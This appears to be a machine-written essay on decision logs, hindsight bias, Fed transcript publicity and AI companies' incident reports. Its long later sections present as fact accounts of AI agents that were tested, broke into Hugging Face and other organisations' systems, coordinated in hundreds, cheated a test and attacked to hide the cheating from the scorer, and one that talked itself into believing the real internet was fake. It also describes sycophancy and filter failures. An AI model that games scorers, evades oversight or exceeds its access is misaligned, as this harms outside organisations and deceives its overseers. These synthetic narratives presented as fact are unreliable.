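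Parnas and Clements compare tidied documentation with mathematics, where people publish a polished proof and leave out the muddle that led to it. They write that readers of software documentation "want to understand the programs, not to relive their discovery". Their own experience supports this approach. The requirements document they cite as a demonstration, for the software of the US Navy's A-7E aircraft, was still helping testers choose their tests years after the software went into service. They also complain, fairly, that when writers put things down in the order they thought of them, readers can't easily find what they need or notice that something is missing. Finding one decision in the 114 pages of Meta's OPT logbook is probably hard for this reason.

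Applying the same advice to accountability would be a mistake. A programmer maintaining the June model needs to understand the current system, and a polished account explains it even if nobody reasoned that way. But suppose the company puts the pathogen filter back in July after a scare. Under Parnas and Clements's rule, the staff would rewrite the documents as if they had always planned to use it. The programmer would still have a clear description of the system, but the public would lose the evidence that the company had once preferred two benchmark points to the filter. The comparison with mathematics also fails here, because a reader can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it but can't check whether the two points were the team's real reason.

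Parnas and Clements do want teams to keep one part of the history, a record of every alternative they considered and why they rejected it. That record would include the looser filter, but the reasons for rejecting it could still be improved afterwards. A company could satisfy both kinds of reader by keeping a dated log that nobody edits as well as a polished document for the people who work on the system. If it publishes only the polished document, readers may mistake it for a history.

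### Hindsight bias

People can also make the past seem more orderly than it was without meaning to. In the classic experiments in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), students in Israel read passages of about 150 words describing events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading the same passage with a final sentence that gave one of the outcomes, a different one for each group, as the true one. The British actually won, so three of those groups got false information.

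| Outcome | Average estimate with no outcome given | Average estimate by those told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely if they thought it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Their belief about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. One group that did not know the outcome rated the relevance of British officers having learned caution only after sharp reverses at an average of 4.28 on a seven-point scale. Students who thought the British had won rated it 5.78. In the same way, R.K.'s objection would look like the most important line in the log if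 somebody misused the June model in August, and like a minor remark if nobody ever did.

Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told a new group of 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In another study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to remember their predictions between two weeks and six months afterwards. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. Staff who wrote up the filter decision in August might therefore remember being more worried in March than they were, and write this in good faith.

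Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two later failures. The successful replication, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderate effect (0.60 standard deviations). Psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other studies, so the failures cast more doubt on how general it is than on whether it exists.

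Writing predictions down in advance may not prevent hindsight bias. The psychologist Mark Rubin quotes a 2026 paper by Blank and colleagues, who expected preregistration (recording a study's plans before running it) to protect researchers from the bias but found no support for this in their test. This doesn't much weaken the case for dating log entries, since readers can consult the entries instead of relying on the memories of people at the company.

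The date on an entry proves that the writer did not know how the June model would turn out. But the writer did know what the team had just decided, and could have come up with the reasons afterward, even on the same afternoon. To prevent that, the team would have to write down its standard before it saw the test results. If an entry from 1 March said "we will keep the filter unless it lowers the test score by more than three points", readers of the 14 March entry could see that the team had broken its own rule.

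### What publicity did to US central bankers

The best evidence on how an audience changes what people say comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members learned that typed transcripts still existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old ones after a five-year delay, and then extended the policy to future meetings. Economists can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew the public would read it. The Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress he feared publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

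Votes were a poor measure of disagreement on the committee, because members often argued against Greenspan's proposal and then voted for it. The economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member spoke in favour of Greenspan's proposal, a higher rate or a lower one. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared the discussions before and after the change and found that members became less likely to voice dissent. Their explanation is that members who care about their careers take a risk by disagreeing in public.

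Other things changed in the 1990s too, including the economy, so a comparison of before and after can mislead. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to get round this by comparing newer members with more experienced ones. Newcomers have more of a reputation to make, so publicity should affect them most. For each measure *y*, such as the number of questions that member *i* asked at meeting *t*, they estimated

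*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + η*E*ᵢₜ + φ(*T*ₜ × *E*ᵢₜ) + εᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is the member's usual behaviour, δₜ covers anything that affected everyone at that meeting, such as a recession, and *E*ᵢₜ is the member's years of experience at the Fed. *T*ₜ is 0 before November 1993 and 1 from then on, and εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms don't explain. The important number, φ, measures how much the effect of experience changed once members expected publication.

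The study analysed two parts of each meeting separately: the discussion of the economy, which members spend weeks preparing for, and the discussion of strategy, where they have to respond to the chairman's proposal. The table gives the change in newcomers' behaviour relative to that of colleagues with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before publication.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of strategy |
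|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers came better prepared and joined in less. They also covered a wider range of topics when discussing the economy and a narrower range when discussing strategy. These effects mostly disappeared when the change was falsely dated to October 1990, which suggests that they did not just reflect an older trend.

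To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how well the topics each member raised predicted what others talked about later. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan, so the researchers think the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. But the topics Greenspan took up weren't necessarily good ones, and the researchers don't claim that the Fed's decisions improved. The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on questions and numbers. The 3.5% effect is small, and when Hansen and colleagues applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent, the result was not statistically significant.

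If the invented company's staff reacted like the central bankers, somebody would probably improve the entry of 14 March by looking up the number of questions in the benchmark. But R.K. would be less likely to object on the spot, especially if she were new. A log could lose more than the Fed's transcripts did, because the Fed's staff typed up nearly everything that members said, while whoever writes a log decides what goes in. The Fed's official statements are closer to a company's published rationale. According to the economist Yuriy Gorodnichenko, they typically sound unanimous, although the transcripts show that policymakers systematically disagree about how monetary policy works. Anthropic's public report on its research speed was likewise less informative than its private one.

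The Bank of England has tried to get the benefit of publicity without the harm. Its rate-setters debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. As Hansen and colleagues explain, the Bank agreed in 2015 to publish transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. An AI company could do something similar by letting staff argue in private and then publishing a signed statement from each of them, including R.K. It could not use the same delay, because the June model would be obsolete long before anyone read the reasons for it. Staff might also settle the matter before the official discussion began. Greenspan used to visit the Fed's governors one by one in the week before a meeting to tell them which way he was leaning.

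### Greg Brockman's journal

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose by creating a for-profit arm. His lawyers used the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as evidence. The court kept the entries sealed until January 2026, according to Index.vn.

When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019, its stated reasons were that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and talented staff, and that it wanted to raise the money while still serving its mission. Brockman's journal contains more personal considerations. In 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). The Ringer (2026) quotes an entry in which he wondered when he would get the chance to "be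 free and truly own my destiny". He also wrote that it would be wrong to steal the nonprofit from Musk.

In court, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Brockman why he had not given most of his stake, by then worth almost $30 billion, to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Molo also pointed to diary entries in which Brockman expressed doubts about the change. Brockman defended the entries and testified that he had never promised Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*).

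The court never decided which reading was right. In May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory (Fortune, 2026), but the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) noted that the jury had avoided the central questions in Musk's case. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the verdict confirmed the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (quoted in the Daily Journal), but a finding that Musk missed a deadline doesn't show why he sued.

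OpenAI's public explanation may well have been true, since training large models does cost billions. The journal suggests it was incomplete, because at least one of the people involved had also been thinking about his own wealth, and companies don't usually put that in an official rationale. The journal doesn't show how much this mattered. People use diaries to complain and to try out ideas they later reject, and a question Brockman asked himself in 2017 was not necessarily a reason for what the company did in 2019.

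The entries are persuasive largely because Brockman doesn't seem to have written them for the public. A decision journal that a company plans to publish would lack this advantage, because its writers would know from the start that outsiders would read it. Few of them would write down what they hoped to earn.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's widely read safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years at the company. He had written the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. A week later he said on the radio that OpenAI's "culture is broken",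 as Simon (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which quotes the essay from TechCrunch, also gives OpenAI's reply that it continues to improve its safety measures. That reply does not answer the criticism, because improving safeguards after each failure is the practice Robinson objects to.

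Robinson's reported criticisms concern the company's culture and pace, and they are not evidence that the reports were false. A system card could describe every test accurately without mentioning that the staff had wanted another month to run them. If the launch date was the real reason testing stopped, readers would need to know that, and they are unlikely to find it under any of the usual headings. Robinson was also writing for an audience, and having just resigned, he had a reason to make the decision look justified. But he was in a good position to know how much time the safety work got.

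Current employees would take a bigger risk by speaking up. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, though TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's departure. Whatever the facts, R.K. might think of those dismissals before contradicting her employer's published log.

### Lawsuits, subpoenas and confidential reporting

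Even a company that never publishes its log has to consider who might read it. In a US lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents. These can include an engineer's notes about a filter, though requests for legal advice are generally protected. Government agencies can demand documents too. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

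It is hard to measure what people decide not to write down, but there is good evidence from another technology company. In August 2024 the federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, and wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail for regulators and opponents in court. Google had trained its employees to be careful about what they wrote, and had set its internal chats to disappear after a day unless somebody chose to keep them.

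A cautious lawyer might be tempted to give similar advice about the entry of 14 March, because the sentence about R.K. would help to prove that the company had heard an objection and gone ahead. Without the entry, the company could more easily say that nobody had foreseen the problem. But a frank record can also help a company show that it took reasonable care, if it ran a test, discussed the result and wrote down its reasons, so the advice to write less is most attractive to a company whose reasons would look bad. A court can also punish a company that destroys documents when the company already expects a lawsuit.

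Aviation has dealt with part of this problem by separating the reporting of mistakes from punishment. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a national reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

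When something goes wrong, a pilot, controller or mechanic can report it to NASA, which removes names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. This gives pilots a selfish reason to be frank that people who write a corporate log don't have.

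R.K. could use a scheme like this to report that her company had dropped a safety filter over a two-point difference that might have been noise. But thousands of pilots fly similar routes, while only a few companies train the most advanced models. If the public report kept enough detail to be useful, people in the industry could probably guess the company, and her manager could guess who had sent it. Without those details, engineers elsewhere could still learn to check whether a small difference was noise, but outsiders could not use the report to decide whether to trust the company that made the June model.

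## Whether readers can test an incident report without the underlying records

AI companies have published incident reports under their own names, without any of the protection pilots get. Suppose the invented company published such a report in September, after its June model gave a user dangerous laboratory instructions. It might write that the user complained on 9 August, that the missing pathogen filter caused the problem, that staff had found no other cases, and that a safeguard added since would have blocked the answer. The user could confirm the date, but everyone else would have to decide how much of the rest to believe without seeing the conversations, the training data or the staff's messages.

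Companies made all these kinds of statements about five episodes in 2025 and 2026. More evidence came out later for three of them, so outsiders can see which statements are consistent with it.

### Two accounts of a flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained the model had become obsequious. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

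OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Most readers would have taken this for a technical misjudgement that nobody had noticed before the release.

The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out three days later and was more self-critical. The update had combined several changes that each looked good separately. One rewarded the model in training for the kinds of answers users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its standard tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, but some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch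 had said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the test and trial results, a decision it now called "the wrong call".

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was overriding the testers' judgment on the basis of automated tests and user trials. The testers had the same role as R.K. in the invented log. For three days, the public had only the first account, which was accurate but left the testers out, so readers could not have learned of the mistake from it.

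OpenAI's admission that it ignored some testers' doubts is easy to believe, because it had nothing to gain by making this up. The admission is also vague, because OpenAI did not disclose how many testers had doubts or whether any asked for a delay. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reported that OpenAI had told the testers to focus on tone and style, whereas OpenAI wrote only that some of them were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. If OpenAI steered testers away from flattery, that is a different failure from the one it admitted. The testers' written instructions would show whether it did.

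The technical cause is harder to check. While the update was live, anyone could confirm the flattery by talking to ChatGPT, but testing whether the thumbs-up reward caused it would mean training the model again without that reward, which requires the training code and the users' ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report running this experiment.

### Three faults in Claude

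A few months later, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. Some suspected the company of quietly serving a cheaper version when demand was high. In a post-mortem published on 17 September 2025, Anthropic blamed three separate faults in its computing infrastructure.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. It affected about 0.8% of those requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August sharply increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one request misrouted. The second and third faults both began on 25 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In the other, a bug in a compiler (software that translates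 programs for a particular chip) sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the model's options.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic understood it. Anthropic said its own tests had missed it, which is plausible. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and every one of them got a wrong answer, a benchmark score would fall by 0.8 points. On a test with 1,000 questions, like the one that might have misled the invented company, nobody could distinguish that drop from chance. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different services, so two users with the same complaint could have had different problems. Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, so even the investigators lacked some of the records they needed.

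Outsiders could check more of this report than of most incident reports. Users had screenshots of the stray characters. Anthropic also published a short program that reproduced the compiler bug on Google's AI chips, which anyone can rent, so an engineer could confirm that the bug was real without seeing Claude's code. The program doesn't show how often the bug affected Claude's answers, and the percentages for the misrouted requests come from server records that only Anthropic has.

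Nobody outside Anthropic could determine whether it had deliberately reduced Claude's quality, as users suspected. Anthropic wrote that it never reduces the quality of its models because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers. Gao and colleagues' method, which detected services that were not running Meta's published models, would need a trusted copy of Claude for comparison, and Anthropic keeps the weights private. Someone who had saved answers from July could have shown that Claude's behaviour changed in August. This would have supported the complaint without establishing that the change was deliberate, because a fault can produce the same bad answers.

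### Eleven months without a filter

In its risk report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a failure that no outsider had complained about. The company uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

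Normally, a log would have shown what the filters had caught. But a marker meant for Anthropic's internal traffic turned off both the blocking and the logging, and none of the traffic went to the company's usual review. For eleven months, neither an employee nor a visitor from METR would have had any records to check.

The raw conversations did survive, and Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 go through every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had harmful as well as legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded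 that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

A reader can find a weakness in this search without seeing the transcripts. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would look like red-teaming, and staff did not read most of the transcripts in that group. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, and 34 of the 378 were worrying, the sample would have about a 5% chance of containing none of the worrying ones. The search therefore suggests that widespread misuse by red-teamers was unlikely, but it can't rule out misuse by a single careful red-teamer.

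The search also depended on Sonnet 5, which flagged one transcript for roughly every 111,000 exchanges. An outsider with access to the conversations could hide known dangerous requests among them and count how many the model flagged. Without such a test, a reader can't tell how many it missed.

Anthropic then corrected its February 2026 report, which had rated the risk as very low while the filters were still off for contractors. It wrote that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and changed the rating for that month to low. It separately raised its current misalignment rating from very low to low because of that summer's cybersecurity incidents. A reader in February could have asked which traffic the filters covered, but the staff who wrote the report did not know about the gap and might have sincerely given a wrong answer.

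The filters were one of several failures in the August report. In another, training accidentally exposed the written reasoning of Anthropic's models to the process that scores them, in between 0.2% and 5.1% of training episodes depending on the model. Anthropic wrote that it had previously believed it had removed almost all the sources of this problem, only to find more. METR's questions had already led Anthropic to correct a similar assurance about Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Readers who had kept the earlier statements could see that this assurance had failed before, and could trust it less without seeing the training code.

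Mowshowitz, who commented on the report at length, had been sceptical about risk reports and admitted to having been wrong. Anthropic had volunteered embarrassing information. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad as these, but had not expected the company to admit all of them, and so thought somewhat better of it. That judgement depended on Anthropic having left out nothing worse, which Mowshowitz gave two reasons to doubt. Anthropic called the failures only a representative sample, and it had redacted the incident that Claude's review picked out.

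Mowshowitz became less confident, however, that the risk was low. Anthropic had presumably made the best case it could, and the arguments were weaker than Mowshowitz had expected. After reading the same document, a reader can without contradiction trust a company's honesty more and its safety less. Anthropic wrote that finding the gap in its filters had made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

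### OpenAI's July notice and August report

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most informative of the five episodes, because OpenAI published a quick notice and then a full report, and outsiders read some of the records in between. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected any of OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own models, which it had been testing, were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

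The table compares that first notice, from OpenAI (2026), with the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Question | Notice of 21 July | Report of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| When did the trouble start? | No date | Staff saw agents with forbidden internet access around 26 May |
| Who noticed? | OpenAI's security team, internally | The team had alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and connected the last of them with Hugging Face on 20 July |
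| Why did the models do it? | They were "hyperfocused" on solving a test | Some tasks may have been impossible, and training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating |
| What did they reach? | Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's research network | Also part of OpenAI's cloud systems and accounts at other companies |

Little in the left-hand column is false. OpenAI's security team discovered suspicious activity internally on 19 July. By then the main attack had been over for six days and Hugging Face had already announced it, but a reader of the notice would have thought OpenAI caught the problem promptly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the missed warnings in its headline after the August report came out, and could not have been written from the July notice. OpenAI had begun to add details before the August report, in dated updates on 28 and 29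 July and a talk at a security conference in early August.

OpenAI admitted in the report that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Hindsight may make those signals look clearer than they were, as it did for Fischhoff's students. The most important signal came on 27 June, when staff investigated an alert, traced it to the agents and advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI describes that decision in one sentence and gives no reasons. The staff might have misunderstood what they were seeing, or understood it and wanted the results. A decision journal entry from that day would help readers tell which it was.

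METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

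The outside researchers disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. In July OpenAI had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, and its August report still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the researchers found the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could keep it from detecting the cheating. The researchers also found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that some 700 of them joined the attack.

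The difference matters to anyone deciding whether such models are safe, because a model that hides its cheating is more worrying than one that only cheats. OpenAI reported that the models had tried to deceive the scorer, but did not give this as the reason for the attack. Three people with the transcripts corrected OpenAI's account in six days, which a reader with only its text could not have done.

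Outsiders could be surest about who was responsible, because two companies with different interests had each kept evidence of the break-in, and the evidence matched. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records.

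Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company gave the agents, and OpenAI did not respond to her question about them. Without the instructions, readers can't judge how much of the blame belongs to the models and how much to the people who set the task. She also noticed that the report was less technical than the one Hugging Face had published on 29 July, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

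### Anthropic changes its explanation

OpenAI's notice prompted Anthropic to start looking for similar cases on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models under test had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic tried to notify the organisations on 27 July but at first reached only two, neither of which had noticed anything. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

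Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents in six of them. It had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic therefore called this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a problem with the models' alignment, meaning that people had set up the test badly and the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation.

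The notice contained enough detail for readers to question this. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. Mowshowitz also used the notice against Anthropic's August risk report, in which Anthropic had argued that its monitoring would probably reveal a seriously misbehaving model. Anthropic had missed these three incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

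On 10 August Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, and 21 colleagues wrote to Anthropic asking it to release its logs. Their sixteenth question addressed the weakest point in the notice, its account of what the models believed. Anthropic seemed to have inferred this from the reasoning the models wrote down, although its own researchers had shown that models often leave out the real influences on their behaviour. They asked whether Anthropic had tested the supposed belief in some other way, for example by rerunning the models under changed conditions.

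Anthropic replied on 24 August without releasing the logs. It mentioned follow-up experiments but gave few results. It also assured Congress that the safeguards on its public models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called this assurance "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld the logs.

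Casar was right about that sentence. To test it, an outsider would need logs showing exactly what the models did at each step, and Anthropic's permission to run the same steps against the safeguards and see whether they are blocked. OpenAI made a similar claim in its August report, that the review system on its commercial products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, and the public can't test that either.

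By then Anthropic had moved away from its first explanation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems. These were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so it can keep believing what suits it, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real.

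Anthropic later published a fuller assessment along with the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which it had promised in July to release within a week. Anthropic was now "most concerned by the misalignment" in that case. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the situation more obvious and reran the model, Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still took offensive actions.

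Casar and the other members of Congress had found the flaw by reading, as Redfield had with the arsenic paper, and in both cases it took an experiment to settle the question. The transcript alone would not have been enough, because the evidence in dispute was what Mythos 5 wrote there about its beliefs. Anthropic had to change the conditions and run the model again without its usual safeguards. Outsiders can now check Anthropic's account of this incident against the transcript, but they can't repeat the experiment. Anthropic said it was withholding the transcripts of the other two incidents to protect the organisations affected.

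### How many other incidents

Casar (2026) also criticised OpenAI in a separate letter of 2 September, complaining that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for a public release. The investigators could not examine the first signs of trouble in May or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and they had warned that their analysis, which relied partly on AI, might contain errors. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) announced that neither company had met the standard of transparency it had asked for.

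Casar asked OpenAI how many times its models had got unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI's reply mentioned earlier activity in May and June but did not describe or count it. A week later Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that the attack looked like a big warning shot to people outside the company, but that related incidents had been happening inside it. The figure of more than 80 in California's lawsuit is still an allegation.

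A detailed report on one incident can't establish whether it was part of a broader pattern, even if every sentence in the report is true. METR still listed this as an open question about the attack after seeing 1,300 transcripts. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs is more useful because it shows how widely the company searched, but Casar pointed out that Anthropic had not specified which period, models and types of test those runs covered. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the search was nearly complete or missed most of the tests that mattered.

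### Which claims readers could test

Admissions held up best. Nobody has since disproved OpenAI's admission that its testers were unhappy with GPT-4o or Anthropic's that its filters were not running, and a company has little reason to invent such things. An admission can still understate the fault, as OpenAI's first account of the flattery did. Readers could also rely on dates and effects when people outside the company had kept records, as the users who saved Claude's garbled answers and the engineers at Hugging Face did.

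Readers could also inspect the arguments. Casar's sixteenth question and the problem with the unread red-teaming transcripts both come from the companies' own words. Readers can also find contradictions between versions of a company's account, provided that the company leaves the old version in place. OpenAI put its July updates above the original notice without rewriting it. If it had followed Parnas and Clements's advice and rewritten the notice to match what it knew in August, readers would have had much more trouble seeing what it had left out.

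Explanations were the least reliable part of the reports. OpenAI's first account of the flattery, its July notice and Anthropic's July notice all gave causes that the companies later had to extend or revise, and each time the later version reflected worse on the company or its model. The first versions weren't necessarily dishonest, since people who write within days of an incident know less. But a reader should treat an early explanation as provisional, especially if it makes the failure look like an unforeseeable accident.

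Readers could not test claims that something had not happened or would not have happened from the text alone. To check whether there were other incidents, they need the records of a search, and to check whether a safeguard would have worked, they need to try it. In the invented company's September report, the date of the complaint is probably right and the missing filter is a reasonable first guess. The report's statements about other cases and the new safeguard deserve little weight until an outsider has searched the conversations and asked the model the dangerous question again.

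## Whether publishing reasons raises public trust

A reader of the September report might trust the invented company more, even though they could not check its claims about other cases or the new safeguard. Many experiments have tested whether institutions gain trust by explaining themselves. Few can show whether people placed their trust well, in O'Neill's sense, because few gave people anything that was wrong.

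Public trust in AI companies has a lot of room to grow. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

### Seeing the discussion or hearing the reasons

In 2009 the political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguished two kinds of openness. With transparency in process, people can follow the discussions and negotiations behind a decision, live or afterwards. With transparency in rationale, they learn the decision and the facts and reasons behind it, but the discussion stays private. The sentence about filtering on the invented company's release page offers only transparency in rationale. The entry of 14 March is closer to transparency in process, because it includes R.K.'s objection and the nine-day option.

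Mansbridge thought publishing the rationale was sometimes the better choice. But she was writing about representatives who need little watching because voters choose them for already sharing the voters' aims. Her argument is harder to apply to a company that profits from an early release.

*Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) points out that a sceptic could dismiss reasons given after a decision as "cheap talk". Someone who believes the reasons are sincere will instead ask how good they are. Others may feel respected because somebody took the trouble to explain, in which case an institution could benefit just by appearing open.

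De Fine Licht, Naurin and two colleagues compared both kinds of openness in an experiment with upper secondary school students. Each student read about a conference where the principal and representatives of students and teachers set rules on mobile phones in class and on complaints against teachers. The account had five versions, and all but the first included reasons for the decision.

| What the students read | How fair they thought the procedure was |
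|---|---|
| Closed doors, no reasons | Less fair than in any other version |
| Closed doors, reasons explained afterwards | Fairer than closed doors without reasons |
| Web camera in the room, no extract from the discussion | No clear difference from reasons alone |
| Web camera, extract showing threats and bargaining | No clear difference from reasons alone |
| Web camera, extract showing respectful argument | Fairer than reasons alone |

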